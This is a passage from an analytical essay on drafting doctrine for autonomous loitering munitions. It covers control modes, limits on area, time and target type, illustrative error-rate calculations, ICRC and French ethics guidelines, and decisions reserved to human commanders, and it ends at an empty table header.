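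Weapons tight raises the question of who confirms that a target is hostile. The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication (AFDP) 3-01 Counterair Operations* distinguishes three levels of identification: whether an object is friendly, hostile or neutral; what type of platform it is; and what it intends to do. Software that recognises the outline of a tank has established its type, but not necessarily whose it is, since both armies may drive the same model. If only a human can confirm that a target is hostile, a mode in which the machine attacks unless stopped cannot run under weapons tight. If the machine's identification counts as confirmation, someone senior must have decided that it does, and the doctrine should include that decision.

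In its doctrine, the Air Force urges "great caution" about autonomous identification even in air defence, its own domain, because of the risk of friendly fire. It also notes that where identification is constrained, a radar control centre may be the lowest tactical level with the authority to engage. The authority to fire therefore moves up the chain of command when identification gets worse, and the rules for entering each operational mode could follow the same principle.

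A status that commanders announce by radio must also reach the machine. If headquarters changes the status from "tight" to "hold" and neither operator changes the setting, the munitions will still be operating under "tight". The mode definition can prevent this by making "hold" return every munition to a mode in which a human selects the target.

### One scale, or a table of functions

The quickest way to describe a mode is as a level on a scale. Cherry and Johnson use three levels from the defence analyst Paul Scharre: semi-autonomous, supervised autonomous and fully autonomous operation, which correspond to a human in, on and out of the loop. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed ten levels in 1978, with separate levels for a machine that acts if a human approves and one that acts unless a human vetoes in time. Unlike a table, a level is short enough to use in an order, so a general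 can tell a whole division to go no higher than supervised operation.

A single level of autonomy does not show which functions the machine has taken over. The American definitions depend on who selects the target, so an operator who picks out a tank on live video is at the same level as one who approves a tank that software has found, identified and ranked first. The second operator never sees the vehicles that the software passed over, or the one it should have ranked first.

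Whether a weapon counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous can depend on whether a human controls firing. In July 2026 the US Marine Corps selected Bullfrog, which JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) describes as detecting and tracking drones and automatically aiming firearms at them. The article presents Bullfrog in a discussion of autonomous weapons already in the field, but a gun that aims by itself and waits for a human to fire would be semi-autonomous under the definition the article quotes.

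Cherry and Johnson also distinguish three dimensions of autonomy that vary independently: what task the machine performs, how the human relates to it, and how sophisticated its decision-making is. A single scale usually measures only one of these, and readers have to assume the others. The American definition is based on the human's relation to the machine. The British Ministry of Defence based its 2018 definition on sophistication, describing an autonomous system as one capable of understanding higher-level intent. The 12 munitions could search the box unsupervised and still not meet the British definition, because they match shapes without understanding intent.

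Mode tables also omit time pressure and workload. A table can assign the "engage" function to an operator without showing that she has eight seconds to perform it, or that she is responsible for six munitions at once. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) sorts the means of human control into three kinds: limits on the weapon's parameters of use, control of the environment, and supervision and intervention by people. Mode tables describe only the relation between human and machine, so they mostly cover the third kind. Yet a munition released for five minutes over empty desert, with nobody watching it, may be under better control than one that needs an operator's permission for each dive over a town.

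The drafter probably needs both the table and the level. The table, with response times and workloads added, should be the definition, and the level can serve as shorthand in orders.

### When to require approval

Approval of each attack and supervision with a veto can look almost identical on a screen, because in both the machine finds a vehicle and shows it to an operator who can prevent the attack. But if the operator does nothing, whether because she is busy, unsure or looking at another vehicle, the machine attacks only under supervision with a veto.

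The workload in the invented mission suggests how often that would matter. If a proper check takes 40 seconds, two operators working without a break for 30 minutes can make 90 checks between them. They can examine every vehicle if the munitions flag 60, but at least 30 go unexamined if the munitions flag 120. Under approval, some of those 30 may be enemy vehicles that get away, whereas under a veto the munitions may dive on any of them, including the excavator.

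For a ship's gun, however, a veto is clearly better. A missile detected 5 km away and flying at 300 metres per second arrives in about 17 seconds, less than half the 40 seconds needed for one check. If the crew does not respond, sailors may die, and the object is very unlikely to be civilian. By contrast, a vehicle driving at 40 km/h covers about 440 metres during a check, and a munition circling overhead can follow it.

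Approval is preferable when there is time for a real check, when a wrong strike would be worse than a missed target, and when many things could be mistaken for targets. All three conditions usually hold for the munitions. The choice is harder when an armoured vehicle is already firing at friendly troops, because each second of checking may get someone killed. Even then, before switching to veto mode, the commander can add operators, keep fewer munitions in the air at once, or have operators check the vehicles nearest the troops first.

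The usual military objection is that approval slows everything down. The analyst Benjamin Lambeth's account of the first six months of major combat in Afghanistan, reprinted by the US Air Force, supports this objection. New technology had cut some links between sensor and shooter from hours to minutes, but an "oversubscribed target-approval process" lengthened the chain again, and fast-moving targets sometimes got away. Lambeth blames senior leaders and distant staffs who intervened simply because they could. His account is a good argument against sending each dive to a remote headquarters for approval, but a much weaker one against approval by two operators who are already looking at the vehicle.

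A stronger objection is that tired operators may approve everything in two seconds, so their approval protects nobody. Whether they do depends on how people behave with such systems, which no mode definition can settle. The definition can at least make meaningful approval possible by capping the number of proposals an operator receives at once.

### Four modes for the invented mission

The table below defines four modes for the 12 munitions. All its numbers are invented. In Select mode, a human finds and selects each target. In Approve mode, a human approves each attack that the machine proposes. In Veto mode, the machine attacks unless a human stops it. In No-link mode, the machine attacks inside the box without contact with its operators.

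| | Select | Approve | Veto | No-link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Operator, on live video | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Identify | Operator | Operator, from the machine's proposal | Machine | Machine |
| Rank | Operator | Operator, from the machine's list | Machine | Machine |
| Engage | Operator orders the dive | Operator approves the dive | Machine, after a 60-second warning | Machine |
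| Assess | Operator | Operator | Operator | Machine |
| Stop | Operator or commander | Operator or commander | Operator or commander | Nobody; the munition disarms at its time limit or the edge of the box |
| If the humans do nothing | No attack | No attack; the proposal lapses after 60 seconds | Attack | Attack |
| Who may order it | Operator | Mission commander | Mission commander, for 10 minutes at a time | The mission commander's superior, before launch |
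| Conditions | Working link | Working link; both operators at their screens | As for Approve; no civilians in view; at most two warnings running at once | No civilians in the box for the whole mission |
| What the crew sees | "You select" | "Waiting for you" | "Will attack in 60 seconds", counting down | "No control" beside the last known position |
| Return to a safer mode | None needed; if the link fails, no new attacks | To Select under weapons hold, or if an operator leaves | To Approve when the 10 minutes end or a civilian appears; to Select under weapons hold | None possible; the munition can only disarm |

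Under the American definitions, Select and Approve are semi-autonomous and Veto and No-link are autonomous. The largest change in the table is between Approve and Veto. If the operator does nothing, the weapon holds fire in Approve but attacks in Veto. The doctrine also sets its strictest working limits on the crew in Veto. The warning lasts 60 seconds so that an operator can finish the 40-second check before the chance to veto expires. Only two warnings may run at once, one for each operator. With four, each operator would need 80 seconds of checking in a 60-second window.

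Only an order given before launch can start No-link mode. If a radio failure could also start it, an enemy with a jammer could put the munitions into their least controlled mode. A munition that loses contact in any of the other three modes must not start a new attack. An order to change to Weapons hold cannot reach a munition in No-link mode, so the superior who orders the mode has to be confident that nobody will need to change the status for the rest of the flight.

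With a village in the box, the condition for No-link is not met, so the commander must choose from the other three modes. No-link is still worth defining. If the doctrine didn't cover operation without a link and the software allowed it, a crew under pressure might find the setting and reasonably assume that nobody had forbidden it.

### How mode definitions fail

Crews can lose track of which mode is active. Suppose one operator puts four munitions into Veto mode to deal with a convoy, then hands over to a colleague who has worked in Approve mode all morning. A box appears around a vehicle, and the colleague is unsure about it. He understands both modes but thinks he is still in Approve mode, where waiting prevents a strike. He waits, and the munition dives because he has not vetoed the attack.

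A coloured label in the corner of the screen would technically meet the Department of Defense's requirement that controls show the system's status, but it probably would not have saved him, since he was looking at the vehicle. The table therefore shows, beside each proposed target, what will happen if the operator does nothing. Requiring all munitions under one operator to be in the same mode would also help, though it would somewhat reduce flexibility. Having the incoming operator read the mode aloud at handover would help too.

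In *How the Fleet Forgot to Fight, Pt. 4*, Filipoff observes that warship combat systems change often through software updates and that crews may need regular retraining to keep up. He adds that scripted training can mask a decline in technical competence. If crews are always told in advance when the mode will change, exercises cannot test whether they would have noticed the change.

Emergency modes can also become routine. Veto mode saves labour and usually nothing goes wrong, so a commander who ordered it once for a convoy has reason to order it again for an ordinary patrol. If the rule merely says "in an emergency", this can happen without anyone breaking it. The French Defense Ethics Committee lists a related risk, the temptation to make "systematic and excessive use" of such weapons because they reduce the danger to soldiers.

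A fixed expiry time is harder to extend unnoticed than a vague deadline. The US Air Force tells commanders who have centralised control in a rare case to go back to normal "as soon as practicable", which a busy staff can put off indefinitely. In the invented doctrine, veto mode ends after 10 minutes unless the mission commander renews it and records a reason. Staff officers should count the renewals. If a quarter of all missions use the emergency mode, either the commanders are misusing it or the normal mode is too slow for the work, and the staff needs to find out which.

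Finally, the settings can drift from the written rule. Suppose the doctrine was written when the munitions flagged a vehicle only at 95% confidence. A unit that finds too few targets lowers the threshold to 85%, and a later software update changes how the machine computes confidence. Approve mode keeps the same name and table, but the operators now get 120 proposals in half an hour instead of 60 and cannot check them all. The same thing could happen on a ship if a doctrine statement written for one sea is left in the computer when the ship moves to another.

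The doctrine needs an annex that lists the value of every setting affecting a critical function, along with the software version for which testers approved it. Before each launch, someone should check the machine against the annex, preferably someone other than the operator, who may want settings that allow more targets.

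## Setting limits on where, when and against what the weapon is used

Deployment limits exist to prevent a munition from being sent to the wrong place, even when it is in the right mode and every setting is as the testers approved it. They matter most in the modes in which munitions attack by themselves, because the mission commander must then judge before launch whether it would be lawful to attack vehicles that nobody has seen yet. In a position paper first published in October 2025 and reissued in December, the ICRC sets a demanding standard for that judgement, under which the commander must ensure that any strike the weapon could make would be lawful, whatever triggers it, anywhere in the area and at any time while the weapon is active.

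Limits on where, when and against what an autonomous weapon is used reduce the number of things that could happen until a person can think them all through. That may be possible for one type of target on an empty plain for ten minutes, but nobody could do it for a town over a whole afternoon.

A military can enforce a limit with an order, a software boundary or a timer. Orders are easy to adapt to circumstances, but also easy to break. A software boundary holds even when the crew is tired, if the munition's position and sensor data are right. A timer is hard for an enemy to defeat because it needs only a working clock, but someone on the military's own side can always extend it.

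### Target type

A limit on target type reduces the risk of attacking something that merely resembles a target. The software enforces this limit through a target profile, the set of measurements (such as shape, heat, speed or radar signature) that triggers an attack. But an object's legal status often depends on how people are using it, which a profile does not describe.

According to the ICRC, what a weapon is set to detect best matches what it may lawfully attack when the targets are military by nature, such as tanks, armoured personnel carriers, military radars and warships. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, purpose or location, like a hotel where troops are staying or a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross. If an army requisitions a civilian lorry to take soldiers to the front, the lorry is a lawful target only while it does that job, but it looks the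 same when it carries a family an hour later.

An enemy who learns that the munitions attack only armoured vehicles may start moving troops in pickup trucks. The unit will then want to add pickups to the target profile, which will sound reasonable because some pickups are carrying soldiers. Under the French rule on changing a weapon's field of employment, the mission commander could not approve this alone. The doctrine should apply the same rule to "temporary" profiles, since an operator may be able to load one in a minute and nobody is likely to remove it afterwards.

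The enemy can also use decoys. A weapon that attacks an inflatable tank wastes a munition, and if the decoy is beside an occupied house, the strike may also kill the people inside. The target-type limit does not prevent such a strike, because the decoy fits the profile.

### The presence of civilians

Keeping the weapon away from civilians reduces the harm to them from both mistaken attacks and attacks on the intended targets. At sea and in the air, a force can declare an exclusion zone and warn ships and aircraft to stay out. On land, it can put up barriers and signs or broadcast warnings, as Boulanin and colleagues describe in their 2020 report on limits. They also cite landmines as a case where fences and warning signs failed to protect civilians.

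The mission commander cannot fence off 20 km² of ground that the enemy holds, so she has to order that the weapon be used there only after someone has observed the area and reported finding no civilians. That report goes out of date, so the doctrine should set a time when it expires. Software can help by excluding fixed places on a no-strike list, such as a school, a hospital or the whole village, but the list can't exclude moving vehicles such as a bus.

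The requirement that no civilians be present usually weakens as its wording changes. "No civilians present" becomes "no civilians observed", and then "no civilians reported", a condition an area can meet simply because nobody has checked it. After a warning, tired staff may also start to treat everyone who stayed behind as a fighter. Civilians who ignore a warning or never hear it are still civilians, and Boulanin and colleagues stress that controlling the environment does not release anyone from the duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions.

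### Area and duration

A smaller area contains fewer things that the munitions could attack by mistake, and fewer that the commander has to know about. The usual way to enforce the limit is a geofence, a software boundary that the munition may not cross. The geofence needs a margin to allow for navigation error and turning distance. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a munition's estimate of its own position may be wrong by 200 metres and that it needs another 300 metres to turn away. The software boundary must then lie 500 metres inside the boundary in the order. If the 20 km² box is a square, that leaves only about 12 km² for the search. Losing 40% of her box gives the commander a strong motive to shrink the margin, so it should be one of the settings she cannot change.

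An enemy can defeat a geofence by falsifying satellite navigation signals, so that the munition leaves the permitted area while its software still registers it as inside. Commanders can also get around the limit without breaking it, by authorizing one 20 km² area after another until together they cover a province. A rule that counts adjoining areas as one would prevent this.

Time limits address a different risk, which is that the facts have changed since the commander relied on them. The longer a weapon searches, the more likely it is that civilians will enter the area or that soldiers will surrender. A timer that disarms the munition enforces the limit well, but the doctrine has to define when the clock starts. If it starts at launch and the reconnaissance pictures were 40 minutes old by then, a 30-minute timer permits an attack based on information that is 70 minutes old. It would be better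 to count from when somebody last observed the area.

Most time limits restart with each launch, so a unit that sends up 12 new munitions every half hour is searching continuously. The doctrine should require a new assessment for each launch.

### How many wrong attacks to expect

An example with invented numbers shows how much these limits can reduce the risk to civilians. Suppose the 12 munitions search a quiet road for 30 minutes. Each detects 6 civilian vehicles an hour and wrongly attacks 0.5% of those it detects, and no operator stops the wrong attacks. The munitions then have 12 × 6 × 0.5 = 36 encounters with civilian vehicles, and the expected number of wrong attacks is 36 × 0.005 = 0.18. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.995³⁶, or about 16.5%, which is roughly one mission in six. The table compares this road with a busy one, and a 30-minute search with a 15-minute one.

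| Civilian vehicles seen per munition per hour | Search time | Encounters | Expected wrong attacks | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30 minutes | 36 | 0.18 | 16.5% |
| 6 | 15 minutes | 18 | 0.09 | 8.6% |
| 60 | 30 minutes | 360 | 1.8 | 83.5% |
| 60 | 15 minutes | 180 | 0.9 | 59.4% |

Halving the search time halves the expected number of wrong attacks on both roads. It also roughly halves the chance of any wrong attack on the quiet road, but on the busy road one is still more likely than not. The commander would have to cut the busy-road search to 3 minutes to match the quiet road's original risk. A 30-minute limit is therefore a poor guide to safety unless the doctrine also specifies the assumed level of traffic. Doctrine could cap the expected number of wrong attacks and let the commander decide how to stay under the cap. On these numbers, 6 munitions searching for 30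 minutes carry the same risk as 12 searching for 15 minutes.

The last column assumes that errors are independent, so that a mistake by one munition makes a mistake by another no more likely. That assumption is weak for munitions that run the same software and view the same road in the same light. At the opposite extreme, the 36 encounters would be three vehicles, each seen by all 12 munitions, and the munitions would always react identically. The chance of any wrong attack would drop to about 1.5%, but all 12 munitions would then attack the same vehicle, so the expected number of wrong attacks would still be 0.18. Real errors probably fall somewhere between these extremes, so accidents would be rarer than the table suggests but more severe.

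### Why the number of real targets matters

An error rate of 0.5% means that 0.5% of the civilian vehicles the munitions detect are wrongly classified as targets. It does not mean that 99.5% of attacks are correct, because that share also depends on how many real targets there are, which statisticians call the base-rate effect.

Suppose that the munitions detect and attack 90% of tanks, and that the box contains 4 tanks and 30 civilian vehicles, each of which the munitions assess once. On average, they will make 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 correct attacks and 30 × 0.005 = 0.15 wrong ones, so about 96% of attacks will be correct. In a box with 1 tank and 300 civilian vehicles, the same munitions and software will make an average of 0.9 correct attacks and 1.5 wrong ones, so only about 38% will be correct. To get back to 96%, the error rate would have to fall from 1 in 200 to 1 in 8,000.

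A unit could therefore report excellent results from a tank battle and, a month later, hit mostly civilians while hunting a single vehicle near a town, without anyone changing a setting or breaking a rule about target type. The doctrine should require evidence that a substantial number of targets are in the box before anyone orders Veto or No-link mode, and the mere possibility that a tank is there should not be enough.

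The ratio also gets worse as the munitions destroy their intended targets. If they destroy all 4 tanks by minute 12, any vehicle they attack in the remaining 18 minutes will be one they were not meant to hit.

### Number of attacks

A cap on attacks deals with that problem and the danger that a shared error sends several munitions at once. If intelligence reports 4 tanks, the doctrine might allow 5 attacks and then require the commander to reassess the situation before permitting more. The ICRC also wants limits on the number of engagements. It cites the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which exempts a weapon from its ban only if, among other conditions, it carries fewer than ten explosive submunitions, each designed to engage a single object and fitted with self-destruction and self-deactivation features. The convention does not cover 12 munitions that a unit launches separately, but it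 is a precedent for limiting the scale of an attack by number.

While the link works, software can count the dives and hold back the remaining munitions when the total reaches the cap. In No-link mode, a munition may be unable to detect how many others have already attacked. The only reliable cap is then the number of munitions the unit launches, so a commander who may make 5 attacks should launch 5 munitions.

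Units can get around a cap by redefining what it counts. Two munitions that dive on one tank might count as one attack or two, and the count might restart with a second flight. Proportionality raises a similar problem because some states assess the military advantage of an attack "as a whole", which could let a commander weigh the benefit of destroying a tank column against the harm from one strike beside a house. The ICRC accepts this for strikes in a concerted attack, such as loitering weapons sent against several radars of one air-defence system, but insists that the whole must be a finite event with defined limits. Strikes on unconnected vehicles that the munitions happen to find in the same half hour would need separate assessments.

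### Weather, jamming and untested ground

All these calculations assume an error rate of 0.5%, which testers can establish only for the conditions in which they tested. If fog raised the rate to 5%, the expected number of wrong attacks on the quiet road in 30 minutes would be 1.8, with an 84% chance of at least one, about the same as on the busy road on a clear day. Limits on conditions keep the weapon where its measured error rate still applies.

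An order can bar launches below a stated visibility, but the weather over the target area may differ from the weather at the launch site. An onboard sensor check addresses this by disarming the munition when image contrast falls too low. Neither measure helps much against an enemy who actively interferes with the weapon. The ICRC observes that hacking, spoofing, countermeasures and unforeseen interactions with other weapons make autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime.

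Jamming is harder to plan for. Outside No-link mode, a munition that loses contact is not allowed to start a new attack, so a cheap transmitter can stop the whole mission. Boulanin and colleagues recommend preparing for jamming by relying more on limits that work without a link, such as a narrow target profile and a fail-safe mechanism. That seems right, but the munitions will then accomplish less against a competent enemy than they did in trials. Commanders will notice this immediately and press for exceptions.

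The usual problem with terrain is that a force assumes its munitions will work on untested ground because it resembles ground where they were tested. A force that has tested them in desert may want to use them on winter farmland, which is also flat and open, but farmland has tractors, balers and barns with metal roofs, and snow changes how warm engines stand out against the ground. A list of approved terrain in the doctrine's annex is a better control than a general instruction to avoid "unsuitable" ground. The annex should include a rule that uneventful missions on a type of terrain do not automatically add it to the list, since a unit that never inspects what it hit may record every mission as uneventful.

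### What the Red Cross would prohibit

The ICRC has asked for binding rules on autonomous weapons since 2021. It would ban two kinds outright.

The ICRC compares using an autonomous weapon to firing blind if its users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain its functioning and effects. It has particular doubts about machine learning that changes how a weapon works after activation, and about complex swarms whose collective behaviour people can predict only as a range of probabilities. It concludes that weapons that learn in this way would probably be indiscriminate by nature, and therefore unlawful under existing law.

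The reasoning is strong for a weapon that retrains itself in flight but less convincing for swarms. Artillery's effects are also predictable only as probabilities, and artillery is lawful if the shells fall within known bounds. A weapon should be judged by how wide its range of outcomes is and whether testers have measured that range. The 12 munitions could meet that standard if they merely divide the box among themselves, but probably not if they jointly work out new tactics.

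The other ban would cover autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people directly. A person's legal status can change in seconds, and the signs depend on context. A soldier who puts down a rifle and raises his hands may produce much the same sensor data as one about to shoulder a weapon. A wounded man may lie still, or stagger towards the enemy for help. States even disagree on whether a white flag means surrender or a wish to negotiate. The ICRC adds that if such weapons could not recognise surrender or injury, large numbers of them might leave no survivors and so breach the rule against denying quarter.

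The ICRC would allow all other autonomous weapons under strict conditions:

- they attack only objects that are military by nature;
- their users limit the area, the duration and the number of engagements;
- nobody uses them where civilians or civilian objects are present;
- people can supervise them effectively and intervene or deactivate them in time, as far as feasible, and where this is not feasible the weapons destroy or neutralise themselves.

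The invented doctrine is looser because it permits Veto mode when no civilians are in view, whereas the ICRC requires that none be present, and civilians can be present without being seen. Read literally, the ICRC's condition would also rule out both autonomous modes if the box contained a single farmhouse, because a farmhouse is a civilian object. Select and Approve would remain available if the operators really choose the targets. But Boulanin and colleagues warn that approving a machine's choices without real thought could turn such a mode into an autonomous weapon "masquerading" as a remote-controlled one.

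The ICRC considers that most of these conditions follow from existing law and match current practice, in which armed forces mainly use supervised autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, away from civilians. That description fits a ship's gun well but fits loitering munitions over a road much less well, and the ICRC itself lists loitering munitions among the developments that threaten to erode current limits. States still disagree about what existing law requires, so for now adopting the ICRC's conditions is mainly a matter of national policy.

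The history of mines helps explain why the ICRC wants bans as well as conditions. States agreed in 1907 that certain sea mines must become harmless once their users lost control of them. They restricted landmines in 1980, added fencing, monitoring and time limits in 1996, and banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 because most of them judged the restrictions insufficient. This history suggests that a rule for keeping civilians away works badly if it depends on their cooperation, though the comparison is not decisive, because a munition that disarms after 30 minutes is much less dangerous than a mine that lies in a field for 20 years.

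### Whether a limit to objects protects people

A rule that allows attacks on objects but not on people spares some people, though not all. An infantryman on foot, a medic, a farmer in a field and a soldier who has surrendered in a trench are all safer if the munition has no target profile for a human being. This is a substantial benefit, because recognising surrender is one of the hardest tasks for a machine.

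However, a tank usually has three or four people inside. Boulanin and colleagues note that the ethical concerns about targeting humans could also apply to inhabited military vehicles, aircraft and buildings. The legal concern remains too. If a tank's crew opens the hatches and climbs out with raised hands, they are now protected, but the munition still detects a tank, and a dive on it would probably kill them. A rule against attacking stationary tanks with open hatches would help a little, if the sensors could reliably detect open hatches.

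Limiting targets to objects that are military by nature can still allow unlawful attacks. Many armies use ambulance versions of their armoured personnel carriers, with the same hull and engine heat. Medical vehicles are protected from attack, but their emblem may be muddy or facing away from the camera. The ambulance would then pass as a valid target under the target-type limit.

The limit gives the least protection to civilians in vehicles that the software misidentifies. Every wrong attack in the table is an attack on an object, and most of the victims would be drivers and passengers. Anti-vehicle mines pose a similar risk, because a mine that a heavy vehicle sets off will destroy a bus as readily as an army lorry. These mines remain lawful, and the ICRC points out that banning anti-personnel mines did not stop states from developing them. It mentions this partly to show that such bans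 leave militaries with useful weapons.

The ICRC's ethical argument also fits poorly with limiting autonomous weapons to attacking objects. KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that ICRC legal adviser Georgia Hinds objected in November 2026 to "life-and-death decisions determined by programming" and said that better technology could not fix this. If it is wrong to let an algorithm determine who dies, it is hard to see why a tank crew should be an exception. The legal argument for the limit is better, because a tank's legal status is far more stable than a person's. A doctrine should therefore adopt the limit because it reduces legal errors, and should not describe it as a rule that keeps machines from killing people.

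### What the limits cost

In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, David Deptula, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, makes the military case against restrictions. He expects most of the proposed restrictions to weaken national security and put more lives at risk. Precise weapons need less explosive, he argues, and software doesn't suffer from fear, hunger, lack of sleep or a desire for revenge. He also argues that forces that find and strike targets faster end wars sooner, and that cheaper uncrewed aircraft could restore a deterrent that prevents some wars altogether. He considers opting out unrealistic because Russia and China will develop the weapons whatever others do. He also questions whether it is moral to restrict one's own forces to avoid possible collateral damage when this leaves an enemy free to commit certain crimes.

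Deptula's best example comes from his command of Operation Northern Watch, which enforced the no-fly zone over northern Iraq. Iraqi forces had placed air-defence weapons close to legally protected sites. Deptula ordered attacks with inert bombs, which contain no explosive, and so destroyed weapons that he could not lawfully have attacked with ordinary bombs. This is good evidence that precision can save civilians, but it is not evidence about autonomous target selection, because people had already identified the targets.

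Deptula argues, much less convincingly, that autonomous weapons are "not indiscriminate" because by definition they can select targets. A munition that picks out a tractor has also selected a target. The legal test is whether the user can direct the weapon at a specific military objective, and the definition doesn't establish that.

His argument about loitering is stronger. Uncrewed aircraft can stay over an area for longer than crewed ones, which gives more time to observe a target before attacking. A short time limit could therefore cause the hasty decisions it was meant to prevent. The doctrine can avoid much of this problem by limiting how long a munition may be armed in an autonomous mode but letting it watch for as long as its fuel lasts, since watching kills no one and updates the information the commander relies on.

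In reply, Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots warn in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) that widespread deployment could weaken long-standing legal protections for civilians. That is a prediction, but recent experience with drones gives some reason to doubt that accuracy is enough to protect civilians. In Sudan, drone strikes caused more than 80% of the 1,390 civilian casualties in the first half of 2026, according to a UN report cited in *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (Mother Jones, 2026). Some of those drones were semi-autonomous. An accurate weapon reduces civilian harm only if its users want to spare civilians and know whom they are aiming at. The Sudanese figure also shows that limits confined to fully autonomous modes would miss much of the present danger, so a doctrine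 should apply its limits on area and civilian presence to Select and Approve as well, adjusted for the operator's view of the target.

Deptula and the ICRC are closer on doctrine than on treaties. He opposes international bans and excessive restrictions, but he accepts built-in control measures, appropriate human oversight and even international guidelines. His argument is compatible with doctrine that keeps munitions out of crowded towns or limits how long they can operate there. A government that sets such limits nationally is not opting out of autonomous weapons, since it can revise its own doctrine if the limits prove too restrictive.

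A shorter search also destroys fewer tanks, however, and a drafter can estimate how many. If the munitions find the 4 tanks in the earlier example at a steady rate, 30 minutes of searching yields 3.6 hits and 15 minutes yields 1.8. On the quiet road, halving the time lets 1.8 more tanks survive and avoids 0.09 wrong attacks, which is 20 tanks for each wrong attack avoided. On the busy road, the ratio is 2 to 1. The surviving tanks may go on to kill soldiers or civilians, so a commander could reasonably refuse the shorter search on the quiet road. On the busy road, she would have a hard time justifying even 15 minutes in an autonomous mode, and would do better to have her operators approve each attack.

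## Reserving decisions to the human chain of command

Missions may have to change once the munitions are in the air, because vehicles move, fog comes in or commanders get new information. But a limit on area or time protects nobody if an operator can quietly change it during the mission. A doctrine therefore names the decisions that only a person in a given role may take during a mission. The invented unit needs five of these reserved powers: approving a substantial change to the mission, cancelling it, deactivating a munition, raising the mode (switching to one in which the machine performs more of the critical functions), and letting one munition give a task to another.

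### What the French guidelines reserve

Seven of the French Defense Ethics Committee's 25 guidelines cover most of this subject. Under guideline 5, only the chain of command may change the targets of a mission in progress or cancel the mission. The command must also systematically evaluate the consequences of the weapon's lethal actions. An officer who doesn't know what the last strike hit can hardly judge whether the mission should continue. In No-link mode the munitions assess their own strikes, so someone would have to carry out the command's evaluation afterwards, perhaps by sending a reconnaissance drone over the box.

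The French original, the Comité d'éthique de la défense's *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie dans les systèmes d'armes létaux* (2021), uses "objectifs" where the English version has "targets". If "objectifs" is read as "objectives", which it can also mean, guideline 5 also reserves to humans a change of purpose, such as from destroying a column to driving it off a road, even if the vehicles stay the same. Adopting this wider reading has little disadvantage for a drafter.

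Guideline 6 keeps every weapon within its employment framework unless the command intervenes, and guideline 7 requires the command to validate any new framework explicitly, even in an emergency. The French text of guideline 7 means "however urgent the operational situation", but the English begins "In any urgent operational situation", which wrongly suggests that the rule applies only in emergencies. The committee accepts that a weapon's ability to adapt is useful when decisions are urgent, but sees a risk of departing from doctrine.

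Guidelines 8 and 9 cover weapons that task one another and learning in flight. They address the risk that software could use what it has learned to change its own rules, or another weapon's, during a mission. If one munition learned to treat lorries as armoured vehicles and passed this on, the target type would change for all 12 without any officer deciding to change it. The committee suggests keeping machine learning offline, where people control the data.

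Guideline 17 calls for mechanisms that keep the weapon under human control, "including emergency deactivation systems if necessary" (the French phrase is closer to "where appropriate"), so a weapon with no emergency off switch could comply. The committee's other suggestions include constant communication, tracking the weapon's position, a device for aborting a manoeuvre, and orders confirmed by two different means. It also wants people to have enough information to predict what the weapon will do next, because otherwise they cannot take over in time.

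Guideline 18 requires the force to qualify critical functions in a way that allows investigation after an incident, so it must record every use of a reserved power.

The guidelines give these powers to "the chain of command", which runs from junior officers to the President. A lieutenant's approval could satisfy guideline 7 as well as a general's, so the doctrine has to specify which level of command holds each power. The software also has to enforce these powers, because if the munitions accept a new box from any console, someone could change the box without the required approval. JURIST quotes Michael Boardman and Fiona Butcher of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, who call for modes that allow humans to intervene and "require their input in specific steps of the targeting cycle".

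### Three kinds of change

Some changes stay within the framework, such as when the operators send four munitions to the northern half of the box or the mission commander ends the search ten minutes early. Nobody above her has to approve these changes, because her superior has already accepted what the munitions may do after them.

Other changes need a new framework because they would allow something that nobody has approved for this mission. Examples are a larger box, a later end time, and a second type of vehicle that the force has already qualified the munitions to attack. The command must validate the new framework before the munitions act on it.

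A new field of employment, such as an untested type of target or terrain, takes the weapon outside the conditions for which the force qualified it. No commander of any rank can approve such a change during a mission, because there is no evidence that the weapon works in the new conditions. Guideline 18 calls for a regulated technical and operational process, which in practice means requalification.

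A crew in a hurry will tend to mistake a new field of employment for just a new framework. A request to "move the box 2 km east", for example, raises a question of terrain as well as area if the ground to the east is winter farmland. Whoever validates a new framework should therefore first check it against the doctrine's annex of approved targets, terrain and weather.

### A test for "substantial"

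A draft UN text, CCW GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), would have required states to ensure that a weapon cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention. An operator with a column driving away from her needs something more definite than an adverb. A usable test is that a change is substantial if it does any of the following:

- adds a type of target;
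- adds any ground to the area;
- adds time;
- brings in a more autonomous mode than the framework allows;
- raises the risk to civilians above the level that the approving officer accepted.

Software can check the first four by comparing the request with the framework. Area and time are on the list because concerns about them have kept a weapon out of service before. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) describes LOCAAS, an American loitering weapon that could search 62 square miles (about 160 km²) for missile launchers. LOCAAS passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially over larger areas or longer missions.

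The test allows no small additions, because a crew could make them repeatedly. If a crew may add 10% to the box without asking, five such additions turn 20 km² into 32 km². The rule may seem pedantic when somebody wants to move a boundary by 50 metres, but an officer who wants to give the crew some room can approve a slightly larger box before launch.

Civilian risk is harder to check because it can rise even when nobody changes the settings. Suppose a market closes and traffic on a quiet road increases tenfold. Munitions attacking autonomously would then make ten times as many wrong attacks on average. The target, area, time and mode are unchanged, but this is no longer the mission the superior approved. The crew should treat the increase in traffic as a substantial change, stop any autonomous attacks and ask the superior. Narrowing the mission can also raise civilian risk, for example if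 the area is cut in half and the remaining half contains the busy road.

### Who holds each power

The American directive, as quoted by Deptula, requires appropriate care from people who "authorize the use of, direct the use of, or operate" these weapons. In the invented unit, the superior authorises their use, the mission commander directs it and the two operators operate the weapons. The directive's phrase does not divide the decisions among them, so the table below uses a division that is entirely invented.

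| Power | Holder | Delegation | Authentication | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
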